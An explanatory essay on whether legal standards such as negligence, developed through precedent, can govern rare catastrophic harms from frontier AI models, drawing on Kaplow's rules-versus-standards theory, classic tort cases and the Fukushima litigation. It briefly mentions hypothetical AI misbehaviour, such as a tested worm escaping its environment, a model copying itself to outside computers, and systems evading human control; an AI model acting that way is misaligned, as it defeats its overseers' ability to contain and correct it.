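# Whether case-by-case legal standards can govern rare catastrophic harms from advanced AI

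## Rules, standards, precedent and rare catastrophe

Governments can control a dangerous activity in two broad ways. They can specify in advance exactly what people must do, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit, or they can impose a general duty, such as "take reasonable care", and leave courts and agencies to decide what it requires as cases arise. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard, and they have argued over the choice for decades.

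Legislatures now face the same choice over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. A duty of reasonable care gets much of its meaning from actual cases, in which someone is hurt and sues, and a judge decides whether the defendant was careful enough. But many people's greatest fear about advanced AI is a disaster that may happen once or not at all. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether a duty defined case by case can do much about such a harm, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

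### When a legal command gets its content

The Harvard legal economist Kaplow (1992) gives the most useful definition in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers give a rule its content *ex ante*, before people act, whereas a standard gets its content *ex post*, after they have acted. In his example of speed on an expressway, a legislature that forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour has settled in advance which conduct is lawful, so a traffic court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the legislature instead forbids driving at an "excessive speed", the court must also decide how fast was too fast.

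A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before people act, leaving mainly the facts to decide afterwards. With a standard, which some authors call a "principle", a court or agency largely supplies the content when it applies the command to particular conduct. The difference is one of degree. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), a survey of the field, illustrates this with water pollution. A lawmaker can list the substances that nobody may release, ban "hazardous" releases and leave a tribunal to determine later which substances are hazardous, or publish a partial list with criteria for the rest. A law that requires "reasonable" testing of AI models and names four tests that count towards it would fall between a pure rule and a pure standard.

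The distinction between rules and standards has little to do with how detailed the law is, although people tend to picture rules as crude and standards as subtle. A rule for expressway speed can be simple (55 everywhere) or complex (a table of limits by weather, vehicle weight and hour of the day). A standard can be either too, depending on how much the court looks into. Under "excessive speed", a busy traffic judge may consider only the road and the radar reading, while another might also hear evidence about the tyres, the driver's eyesight and the emergency that had him hurrying. Courts ration their effort, and Kaplow observes that nobody commissions a stack of expert studies for a negligence dispute over modest sums, and that many tax codes and safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked for a sensible regime.

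A decade before Kaplow's article, Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* drew a similar contrast using airline pilots. In 1959 the US aviation regulator barred people from flying commercial airliners once they turned sixty. Diver compared that rule with a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" and with a set of tables that would disqualify pilots by combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit and the tables both settle in advance who may fly, but the tables are far more detailed.

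Diver compared the three versions on transparency (whether the words have a well-defined meaning for their audience), accessibility (whether people can apply them without excessive effort) and congruence (whether they produce the behaviour the lawmaker wanted). Everyone understands a cutoff at age 60, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may miss some who should stop. "Unreasonable risk" matches the policy closely but means different things to different readers. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are a chore to use. Like the age cutoff, a legal threshold based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model is easy to check but only loosely related to the danger the lawmaker has in mind.

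### Wording, timing and the trigger for enforcement

Arguments about AI law often conflate three questions that can be answered separately: how open-ended a law's wording is, when someone decides what it requires, and whether enforcement has to wait for harm.

A vaguely worded law can still have its content settled in advance. Diver noted that if everyone in aviation already understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague wording would be as clear as an age limit. Kaplow makes the same point about pollution. If everyone knows that the tribunal will rely on a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous, a general ban on hazardous releases works almost exactly like a list of banned chemicals. A law that looks precise can also leave much of its content to be settled later. Suppose a legislature requires every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations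 to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation before release. Until somebody decides which evaluation counts and what score is a pass, the threshold determines only which models the law covers.

Harm-triggered enforcement begins only after someone has been injured, as in most negligence suits. Conduct-triggered enforcement can begin as soon as someone breaches a duty, whether or not harm has followed. Police can issue a speeding ticket without waiting for a crash, and they can do the same under a standard that prohibits driving at an "excessive speed". Standards are associated with waiting for victims because negligence law combines the two, but Kaplow's definition of a standard does not require harm to come first.

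Crossing the three questions gives eight combinations, of which six seem to matter for frontier models. All the examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Wording | When the content arrives | What starts enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Late | Harm | Criminals use a model to disable a hospital network, and patients' families sue the developer for lack of reasonable care |
| Open | Late | Conduct | A state attorney general seeks a penalty from a developer that released a model without "reasonable safeguards", though nobody has yet misused it |
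| Open | Early | Conduct | The statute demands "adequate" security, but the regulator has published a checklist and fines any developer that skips an item |
| Exact-looking | Late | Conduct | Developers above a computing threshold must pass "a dangerous-capability evaluation", and a court later decides which tests qualified |
| Exact | Early | Conduct | Developers must encrypt their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by a named method, and inspectors fine those that do not |
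| Exact | Early | Harm | The same encryption duty applies, but only people injured through a theft of the weights can sue over a breach |

Licensing does not fit neatly into the table. An agency that must decide whether a model is "safe enough" before its developer may release it applies a standard to a particular case, but does so before the conduct takes place. Kaplow remarks that for licences and injunctions the difference between *ex ante* and *ex post* content may be moot, since a definite answer arrives before the decision has its effect.

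The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with such a situation in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the federal Securities and Exchange Commission was deciding whether to approve their reorganisation plans, and they wanted to convert the stock into shares of the new company. No rule forbade this, and nobody had shown fraud. The Commission still refused, finding that the conversion would not meet the statute's general standards, including that a plan be "fair and equitable". The Court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that an agency must be free to act by individual order because it may meet problems it could not have foreseen, may lack the experience to turn a tentative judgment into a rule, or may find a problem too varied for any general rule to capture. But the Court added that because an agency, unlike a court, can write rules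 for the future, it should fill gaps in a statute by rulemaking as far as it can.

### Adjudication, precedent and negligence

In *Chenery*, the Commission acted by adjudication, the decision of a particular case by a court or agency. Some adjudications become precedents, which guide or bind those who decide later cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, courts in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States must follow a binding precedent even if the earlier judges got the law wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. Higher courts bind lower ones, so a federal trial judge must follow the appeals court for the region, but the appeals court does not have to follow the trial judge.

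According to Kaplow, precedent converts a standard into a rule, though perhaps only partly. Once an appeals court has held that driving 80 miles per hour in fog is excessive, later drivers have advance notice of this, and later judges have less to decide. Other statements, such as an agency's public explanation of how it interprets a statute, have some of the same effect but less authority.

Precedent turns standards into rules slowly. Most cases create no precedent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. A later court may also *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to some difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling that leaves the earlier result standing. It can also be unclear how broadly to read a ruling. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with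 a decomposing snail in it, and the judges held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. That ruling could be read as covering drinks, things people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The first appellate decision on a frontier model would raise a similar question about whether it governed chatbots, models whose weights anyone can download, or all software that acts on a user's behalf.

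The standard at the centre of the AI debate is negligence. Open Casebook's teaching materials *Breach of Duty* reprint the definition from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law. A person is negligent if they do not exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances", and the primary factors in judging this are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. A plaintiff must also prove that the carelessness caused an injury, so a negligence suit has to wait until an injury has occurred.

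Those three factors come from a case about a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee who looked after her had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke away. She sank with her cargo of flour. The Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand reviewed thirteen earlier decisions on unattended vessels and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability, he wrote, depends on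 whether B is less than P multiplied by L. Under this test, known as the Hand formula, a precaution is required when its burden is less than the expected harm.

The court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour where barges moved constantly during short January days, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The judges expressly left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. After a century of litigation over a common kind of accident, courts had a workable test but few specific rules that a barge owner could have looked up.

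As an invented example, suppose an AI developer could spend $5 million on extra security testing before a release and so remove a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. P times L is $10 million, more than the testing costs, so under the formula the developer must do it. If the chance is one in 50,000, the expected harm falls to $2 million and the developer may lawfully skip the testing. The result depends on the estimate of P. Harbour workers had a fair idea of how often moorings gave way, but two careful people could easily differ by a factor of five on the probability of an accident that has never happened.

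It is also unclear whose costs B should include. Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of risk, so failing to slow down is unreasonable. If the passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, the delay also reduces the supply of care by about $480. Slowing down then costs society $530, more than it saves, but on Perry's account the traditional definition of reasonable care excludes the patients' losses, so the driver is still liable. The same issue arises when an AI company defends a quick release by pointing to the medical research its model will speed up. Some torts scholars reject cost-benefit balancing altogether, as a distortion of the older question of what a reasonable person would have done.

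### What is rare, and what is frequent

In this debate, catastrophic harm means mass death or very large economic loss from one event or a linked series of events. Legislatures that have defined the term in law set their own numerical thresholds.

"Rare" is the more ambiguous word. It can mean that an event has a low probability in any given year, or that it has never happened, which leaves no record from which to estimate its probability. People confuse the two, but a clean record is weak evidence of a low probability. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of striking each year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding it for a decade would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and the chance of avoiding it for half a century would still be about 60 per cent. A 1 per cent annual chance of mass death is an appalling risk, yet people living with it would probably see no disaster for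 a long time.

The law can also have frequent decisions to govern even when disasters are rare. Companies that build frontier models make safety decisions all the time, such as whether to start a training run, what to leave out of the data, which employees may access the weights, whether to connect a model to the internet, and whether and to whom to release it. Most of these decisions recur with each new version. A legal duty of care or a detailed rulebook applies to all of them, including the great majority that lead to no harm.

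The number of court cases does not closely track how often people make the decisions at issue or how often disasters occur. Kaplow warns that an activity may be very common even though reported adjudications are few, because harm is unlikely or hard to detect, or because the parties settle quickly. A clear rule can also keep cases few because countless people comply with it easily. Conversely, a large number of negligence disputes does not show that each situation is common, since some involve circumstances so peculiar that they were never likely to arise. With AI, suits over ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's false statement about a named person, could become plentiful while no catastrophe has occurred. Those suits may well yield precedents about what developers owe to the public, which a later court could extend by analogy to a much larger danger or distinguish and start again.

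Advocates of detailed rules argue that a duty such as reasonable care gets much of its meaning from how courts apply it to actual cases, and that for rare catastrophes those cases will come too late or never. They conclude that before anyone trains or releases a dangerous model, lawmakers must specify what its developer has to do.

Those who prefer standards reply that nobody can foresee what new models will be able to do, so requirements fixed today will guard against some of the wrong dangers and miss some real ones. They argue that a general duty still covers conduct that no drafter imagined, because whoever applies it can consider what developers knew, or should have known, when they acted.

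## The argument that precedent will not arrive in time

The argument that detailed rules are needed because precedent will come too late is easiest to examine one step at a time:

1. A standard such as "take reasonable care" gets content that developers can use only from decided cases.
2. Courts decide such cases only after someone has suffered an injury and sued.
3. Catastrophic failures of AI systems will be few, and there may be only one.
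4. The first may be beyond repair, because it kills a great many people or does more damage than anyone could pay for.
5. So lawmakers must settle beforehand what developers have to do.

The argument's conclusion does not quite follow as written. Courts may see hundreds of smaller AI accidents before any catastrophe, and developers might learn from those rulings how to prevent one. The argument must also assume that rulings about ordinary harms offer little help in preventing catastrophic ones. Licensing each model before release would also allow decisions before any harm occurs, without detailed rules.

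### Who makes the argument

No single author seems to make the whole argument, though several make parts of it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) come closest in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They observe that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, develops only as fast as relevant cases reach court, unless a legislature steps in. Years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. The parties also settle the vast majority of viable claims, so those claims produce no ruling.

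They add that tort law works badly for very large harms. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for an enormous loss because they think full liability would be unfair or bad for society. Even when they do not, a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $200 billion would lose the same amount whether its model did $200 billion of damage or $20 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award.

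Van der Merwe and his co-authors draw a milder conclusion than step 5. They want both regulation and tort law, though they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They think tort law adapts better in some respects, because a court can decide what care was adequate in the case before it, while a regulator has to keep updating its requirements as the technology changes.

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the claim about rarity. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that is hard to predict, has an extreme impact and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI could cause such events because its capabilities can appear suddenly as developers build larger models and use more data. He also argues that market forces are unlikely to prevent diffuse harms to society because the companies do not bear the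 cost. He proposes principles for regulating before harm occurs.

Other scholars want regulation in advance for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) names Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski among those who favour advance regulation because it might prevent harms, whereas litigation would only compensate for them. This reason would hold even if AI accidents were as common as car crashes.

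Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, goes further in separating the case for regulation from the argument about precedent. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main tort for governing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots and AI agents run. Because these models can do so many different things, he thinks a broad and flexible duty suits them better than the alternatives, and he expects courts to be able to improve it in small steps. He still considers regulation in advance urgent, because a developer facing insolvency has too little reason to take care and because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In his view, no amount of further case law would fix either problem, so someone can reject the argument that precedent will arrive too late and still support regulation.

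### Reasoning from older cases

Few courts have ruled on the care that a frontier developer owes, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, courts applying negligence to AI draw on existing precedent in their jurisdiction or on analogies from similar cases. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* also says that tort law has a long record of adapting its core concepts to new products. Three well-known decisions suggest how much a developer could learn from such cases.

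In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Britain's House of Lords had to decide how small a risk people may ignore. In 1947 a batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the boundary fence, whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. It struck Bessie Stone about 100 yards away, in the road near her house. Players had hit a ball into the road perhaps six times in thirty years. The judges accepted that someone could have foreseen the accident, but held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person would have thought it right to do nothing. He said the answer depended on how likely an injury was and how serious it would probably be. He did not think the difficulty of precautions should count, and said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

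Bolton v Stone could be read to mean that an AI developer is not negligent merely because an accident was imaginable, and that a small chance of mass death weighs far more than the same chance of a head injury. But the judges could estimate the risk from thirty years of cricket, and no one has a comparable record for a new AI model. Lord Reid also did not say how likely harm must be for a risk to count as "substantial".

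*The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966) narrowed the circumstances in which people may ignore small risks. In 1951 the crew of the tanker *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and two days later it caught fire, damaging the wharf and two ships. The wharf's owners sued first. They lost in 1961 because the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, accepted that the ship's charterer could not reasonably have foreseen that furnace oil would burn on water.

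The owner of the two damaged ships brought a separate case on different evidence. This time the trial judge found that a ship's officer would have known the oil could ignite, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held the charterer liable. Lord Reid, again giving the reasons, explained that *Bolton* allowed a reasonable person to neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The crew could have stopped the spill at no expense, and discharging the oil was illegal anyway.

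Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a hypothetical accident to which this reasoning would apply well. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. If the developer could have disconnected the environment at almost no cost, a lawyer could cite *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* even though the escape had seemed very unlikely. The precedent would be much less useful if the precaution were delaying a product worth billions by six months. Even Lord Reid was inconsistent here, refusing to consider the cost of precautions in 1951 but weighing it in 1966.

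The two appeals about the same fire also show how much a ruling can depend on who sues. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the danger was foreseeable, because their men had gone on welding near the oil and, under the law at the time, their own carelessness would have defeated their claim. The shipowner had no such reason to avoid the argument. Reading only the 1961 decision would have given a misleading idea of the danger.

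*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned a new safety device, the radio receiver, that most tug owners did not yet supply. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts that would have led a prudent master to seek shelter, and other tugs with working radios did so. Neither of these two had a working receiver. Learned Hand, who fifteen years later wrote the opinion on the unattended barge, held that this made the tugs unseaworthy. A whole industry may lag behind in adopting available devices, he wrote, and courts must in the end say what is required. Although seaworthiness is a maritime law concept, lawyers commonly cite the case in negligence disputes.

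This matters in an industry of a handful of companies, where common practice may be whatever three or four of them do. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that did follow them could still lose under *The T.J. Hooper* if everyone had neglected an obvious precaution. But the precaution in that case was a radio receiver, which was cheap and fairly reliable, and weather forecasts were already on the air. The worst dangers of AI may have no comparable precaution. Ramakrishnan points out that some of them, such as a system evading human control, are not yet well understood, and a court cannot fault a developer for failing to install a safeguard that nobody has invented.

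A good lawyer could therefore already advise an AI company to fix security holes when the fix is cheap, write down its reasons for accepting a risk and not rely on what its competitors do. She could also draw on statutes, industry standards and expert opinion, which courts consult when they judge whether a company took reasonable care. But she could not say what score on a biological-weapons evaluation makes a release unreasonable, or how many months of testing are enough.

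Analogies to past cases can also conflict. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that some courts have allowed suits against manufacturers that failed to protect their products against misuse, while others have shielded gun makers even where the misuse was foreseeable. Courts could apply either line of cases to a developer whose model helps a criminal. Each US state has its own tort law, so the developer could be open to suit in one state and shielded in another.

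### How many cases it takes to settle a question

AI cases are not especially rare. Ramakrishnan reports that US courts have begun to hear the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal trial court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025. Suits over the AI intrusions of 2026 may follow. If developers can learn something about catastrophic harms from rulings on ordinary ones, it matters how many rulings it takes to make the law reasonably clear.

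Kaplow gave several reasons to expect delay. Settlements produce no ruling. A court that does decide may limit its ruling to the facts of the case, so the next defendant still has to guess what the law requires. People who act before the ruling cannot rely on it. If a case about an AI model takes five years, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by the end, and Hogan Lovells notes that updates and retraining can make it hard even to identify which version caused an injury.

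Individual lawsuits are also a poor way to pay for research. Kaplow's figures of 1,000 suits at $50,000 each come to $50 million, so a $1 million study that established the right precaution for all of them could easily be worth the money. But neither side in any one suit would pay for it, since nearly all the benefit would go to people in the other 999. The first court would have to rule on too little evidence, while a lawmaker could commission the study once and write a rule for everyone.

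A catastrophe reverses this problem because billions are at stake, so both sides can afford any number of experts. The experts' evidence may be excellent, but they can only provide it after the event.

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether courts settle on a stable answer when they do get plenty of cases. They studied the economic loss rule, under which a person cannot sue in tort for a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of reinstalling them but may have a claim under the contract. If the rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort, because the carelessness has damaged other property.

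The researchers collected every US state appellate decision they could find that applied the economic loss rule to a construction dispute between 1970 and 2005, 461 in all. For each, they recorded whether the court had made an exception and, if so, which one. Some exceptions, such as fraud, had support in the vast majority of states. The researchers classed others as idiosyncratic, such as a ruling that the rule applied only to commercial plaintiffs. If courts were converging, the idiosyncratic exceptions should have died out. The researchers examined the legal doctrine in each opinion rather than counting who won, because appealed disputes are an unrepresentative sample and win rates could mislead.

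The courts did not converge on any version of the rule, whether strict or with the widely accepted exceptions. They seemed to be moving towards agreement for the first twenty-five years, but in the last decade they increasingly invented exceptions that only a few states accepted. Adherence to the rule grew in some states and shrank in others, and courts reached contradictory results in cases that looked nearly identical. The result was awkward for Posner, a co-author and federal judge who had argued in 1973 that judges have incentives to make the law efficient.

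There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. The authors chose a contested question on the border between contract and tort, and they expect courts to agree faster on less controversial ones. A builder may also get adequate guidance from the courts of one state even if the other forty-nine disagree. And the 461 decisions average only about nine per state over thirty-six years, or one every four years.

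Still, a developer's duty of care for frontier models is likely to be at least as contested as builders' liability, and the technology changes much faster than construction did. But the study is poor evidence for written rules, because the economic loss rule was itself fairly close to one and courts kept making exceptions to it. Judges would also have to interpret a precise AI statute, though a legislature could amend it if it disliked the result.

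### Fukushima in court

The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a useful test because it was rare and enormously costly, and it reached court. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused three reactors to melt down. In 2012 more than 40 shareholders of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sued five former executives on the company's behalf for 22 trillion yen (about $153 billion), according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. Three of the executives also faced a parallel criminal case.

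| Date | Court | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal trial | All three not guilty |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' suit | Four former executives must pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal appeal | Not guilty verdicts stand |
| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final criminal appeal | Two not guilty; the third had died |
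| 6 June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the shareholders' suit | Four not liable; payment order cancelled |

The central dispute in the civil case was whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. The government's 2002 long-term earthquake assessment pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The wave that wrecked the plant was about 15 metres high. The shareholders argued that the executives could have prevented the disaster if they had listened to the research, for example by moving an emergency power source to higher ground. The executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible.

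The District Court sided with the shareholders, finding that the executives could have prevented the disaster with due care, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*. Three years later, the High Court found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. It held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

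The acquittals and the 2022 award were less contradictory than they seemed, because criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts. The two civil judgments are harder to reconcile. They concerned the same executives and the same disaster, but the courts disagreed about how seriously a careful director should have taken an uncertain official forecast. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* reports both 2025 rulings.

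The result would have given little guidance to a director of another nuclear company. The courts gave their first civil answer eleven years after the disaster and the opposite answer three years after that, and even then the shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Japan's nuclear regulator had brought stricter tsunami requirements into force in 2013, nine years before the first civil judgment. The 2022 award, which Taipei Times (2025) describes as the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, was also more than the four defendants could have paid.

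A director who took the High Court's view at face value might conclude that a disputed long-range forecast does not require urgent action. That would be worrying for rare disasters, because experts nearly always dispute forecasts of events that have hardly ever happened. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained that under the ruling nobody could ever be liable, because predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe uses the case to ask how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely and extremely damaging accidents, a question Japanese courts have answered in sharply different ways.

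AI developers might find it harder to argue that a disaster was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that many experts have warned of serious misuse and that many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility, which should help a plaintiff show that it was foreseeable. But a general warning that models could help criminals build weapons is very different from evidence about a particular model. A company could accept the general danger and still argue, as the TEPCO executives did, that the studies at issue were not credible. Fukushima is also only one disaster, and the suit concerned what directors owed their company under Japanese law, which gives precedent a less formal role than English or American law does. The case still shows that courts can take a very long time to decide what care required, and that they may end up disagreeing.

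### What remains of the argument

Developers can already learn something from old cases, industry standards and expert opinion, mostly about precautions that are cheap and known to work, so the claim that they get usable content only from decided cases is too strong. But they lack guidance on costly or unproven precautions against harms that nobody has measured, and many of the most important decisions about frontier models seem to involve such precautions.

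Private negligence suits require an injury, but public authorities can also enforce legal standards before anyone gets hurt.

Catastrophes will probably be few, but courts can also learn about AI from ordinary accidents. The shortage of lawsuits about the precautions that prevent catastrophes is a more serious problem. A developer that guards its model weights badly but never suffers a theft has injured nobody, so nobody can sue it for negligence. The same goes for sloppy containment during internal testing. Rulings about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide may clarify how companies should test conversations with vulnerable users, but they would probably offer little guidance on keeping a dangerous model from escaping or being stolen.

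The objection that the first disaster may be beyond repair remains almost entirely unanswered. No ruling can compensate the dead, and if the damage were large enough, no company could pay for it. How much this weakens the case for a duty of care depends on whether fear of liability leads developers to take precautions before any court has ruled.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. When precautions against very large harms are costly, someone has to decide how much is enough before the model is built or released, because a court is likely to do so too late. This could be a legislature writing rules or a regulator judging one model at a time. If Kolt is right that AI's capabilities are hard to predict, a legislature that writes the requirements years in advance will face the same uncertainty that the Tokyo courts disagreed over.

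## Frequency in the economic theory of rules and standards

Kaplow's 1992 article is the best-known economic account of when lawmakers should use rules and when they should use standards. Kaplow concludes that rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit rare conduct, which seems at first to contradict the argument about precedent. Deciding in advance what the law requires takes research, which is wasted if the event never happens. Under a standard, a court only has to consider the events that do occur. People who fear an AI catastrophe also start from its rarity, but they conclude that lawmakers should write rules now.

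The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplow measures frequency by the number of acts a law governs, while the argument about precedent depends on the number of lawsuits. A rule on testing models before release would apply to every release, so the research behind it would not be wasted even if the disaster never came.

Kaplow's conclusion fits better where a rule governs only the emergency, such as what a developer must do once a model has copied itself to outside computers. Developers might never need that rule, but its value depends on the stakes as well as on how often it applies. An emergency rule that cost $2 million to draft and had a one-in-100 chance of ever applying would be worth having if it saved more than $200 million when it applied.

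### Who takes legal advice

In Kaplow's model, lawmakers first write the law. People then decide whether to pay for legal advice and how carefully to act, and finally an authority applies the law to some of them. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers must work out what it should require. A standard costs more to interpret and enforce because a lawyer must predict what a court would decide instead of looking up the answer, and the court must then decide it. Lawmakers pay for drafting once, but the costs of advice and enforcement recur, so they add up when the conduct is common.

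The comparison also depends on whether people take advice at all. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, gives a short restatement of the possibilities. (He is the son of Richard Posner, the judge who co-wrote the study of the economic loss rule.)

If nobody takes legal advice under either a rule or a standard, people act on their own guesses about the law, and the accident rate is the same under both. A rule then saves money only in court. Lawmakers should write a rule only if the extra cost of drafting it is less than the number of cases times the extra cost of judging each one under a standard.

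If people take legal advice under both a rule and a standard, they learn what the law requires and again behave the same way under each. But advice about a standard costs more, so a rule also saves money for everyone who would ask a lawyer.

People may also get advice about a rule but not about a standard, because advice about a standard costs more. Unlike in the other two cases, the form of the law then changes how people behave. Those who know the rule take better precautions and have fewer or less serious accidents, so lawmakers must also count the value of the avoided harm, less the cost of the precautions.

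### A worked example

Suppose that lawmakers are comparing a detailed rule on testing frontier models before release with a general duty to test them "reasonably". All the numbers here are invented. Over five years:

- the rule costs $20 million more to draft;
- developers make 200 release decisions;
- legal advice on each decision costs $50,000 more under the standard;
- lawmakers expect 0.05 court cases (roughly a one-in-20 chance of a single case), and a case costs $5 million more to decide under the standard.

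If developers take legal advice under either a rule or a standard, the standard adds $10 million in advice costs (200 × $50,000) and $250,000 in expected court costs (0.05 × $5 million). The total of $10.25 million is about half the $20 million that the rule would cost to draft, so lawmakers should choose the standard.

Now suppose that developers take advice only under the rule, at $25,000 per decision. That adds $5 million, bringing the rule's total cost to $25 million. Suppose also that developers who know what the law requires test more carefully, which cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.01 percentage points. The reduction is worth $10 million a year, or $50 million over the five years, so lawmakers should choose the rule.

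| Who takes advice | Extra cost of the rule | Extra cost of the standard | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 million | $0.25 million | Standard, by $19.75 million |
| Every developer, under either form | $20 million | $10.25 million | Standard, by $9.75 million |
| Every developer, but only under the rule | $25 million | $50.25 million, of which $50 million is expected harm | Rule, by $25.25 million |

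In the last case, the rule breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by about 0.005 percentage points. In practice, some developers would probably pay for advice on a vague duty and others would not. If the danger is spread evenly over the 200 decisions, the rule is cheaper than the standard when developers under the standard would make more than about 28 per cent of those decisions without advice.

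The example leaves out the cost of the extra testing, which could easily be more than everything else in the table. The rule's advantage of $25.25 million is about $126,000 per release, and a serious evaluation of a frontier model could cost far more. At $1 million per release, the testing would cost $200 million, and the yearly chance of disaster would have to fall by about 0.045 percentage points to justify it. This mainly affects how much testing the law should demand, since a judge applying the Hand formula would not require tests that cost more than the harm they prevented. But if a rule demands too much testing, it does so for all 200 releases.

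Kaplow notes that even a dozen similar acts may be enough to justify a rule. With the numbers above, a dozen releases would save $600,000 in legal advice, so a narrow rule that cost less than that to draft would be worth writing. A requirement to encrypt model weights by a named method might qualify, though a complete code on dangerous capabilities would not. Kaplow also notes that a standard can be costly even if no court ever applies it, because people still pay to find out what it might mean. In the second row of the table, advice accounts for $10 million of the standard's $10.25 million cost and litigation for only $250,000. A lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that a standard is cheap.

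### The first precedent

Kaplow also considers a standard that becomes something like a rule because the first court decision binds later courts. The main remaining difference is timing, since a legislature does the research at the start, whether or not anyone turns out to need it, while a court does it only if a case arises.

A standard with precedent can cost much less than a rule if a case comes early. Suppose in the example that developers take advice under either form and that a suit settles the question at the end of the first year. Developers would have spent $2 million on extra advice for the first 40 releases, and the suit would have cost $5 million. Society would have the equivalent of a rule for $7 million instead of $20 million.

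But at 0.05 cases in five years, such a suit would occur about once a century. Even if the ruling came on the first day whenever there was a case, precedent could save on average at most 5 per cent of the $10 million spent on advice, or $500,000. Litigation delays are therefore only part of the difficulty with rare harms, because precedent has very little value in the model when cases hardly ever arise.

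### What the example takes for granted

In the second row of the table, developers who pay for advice about the standard learn what a court would require. This is plausible for a duty with a long history. Eric Posner describes lawyers advising on a standard as studying case law to predict what a court would do. A lawyer advising on "reasonable" testing of a frontier model has hardly any cases to study, so the developer might pay the extra $50,000 and learn little.

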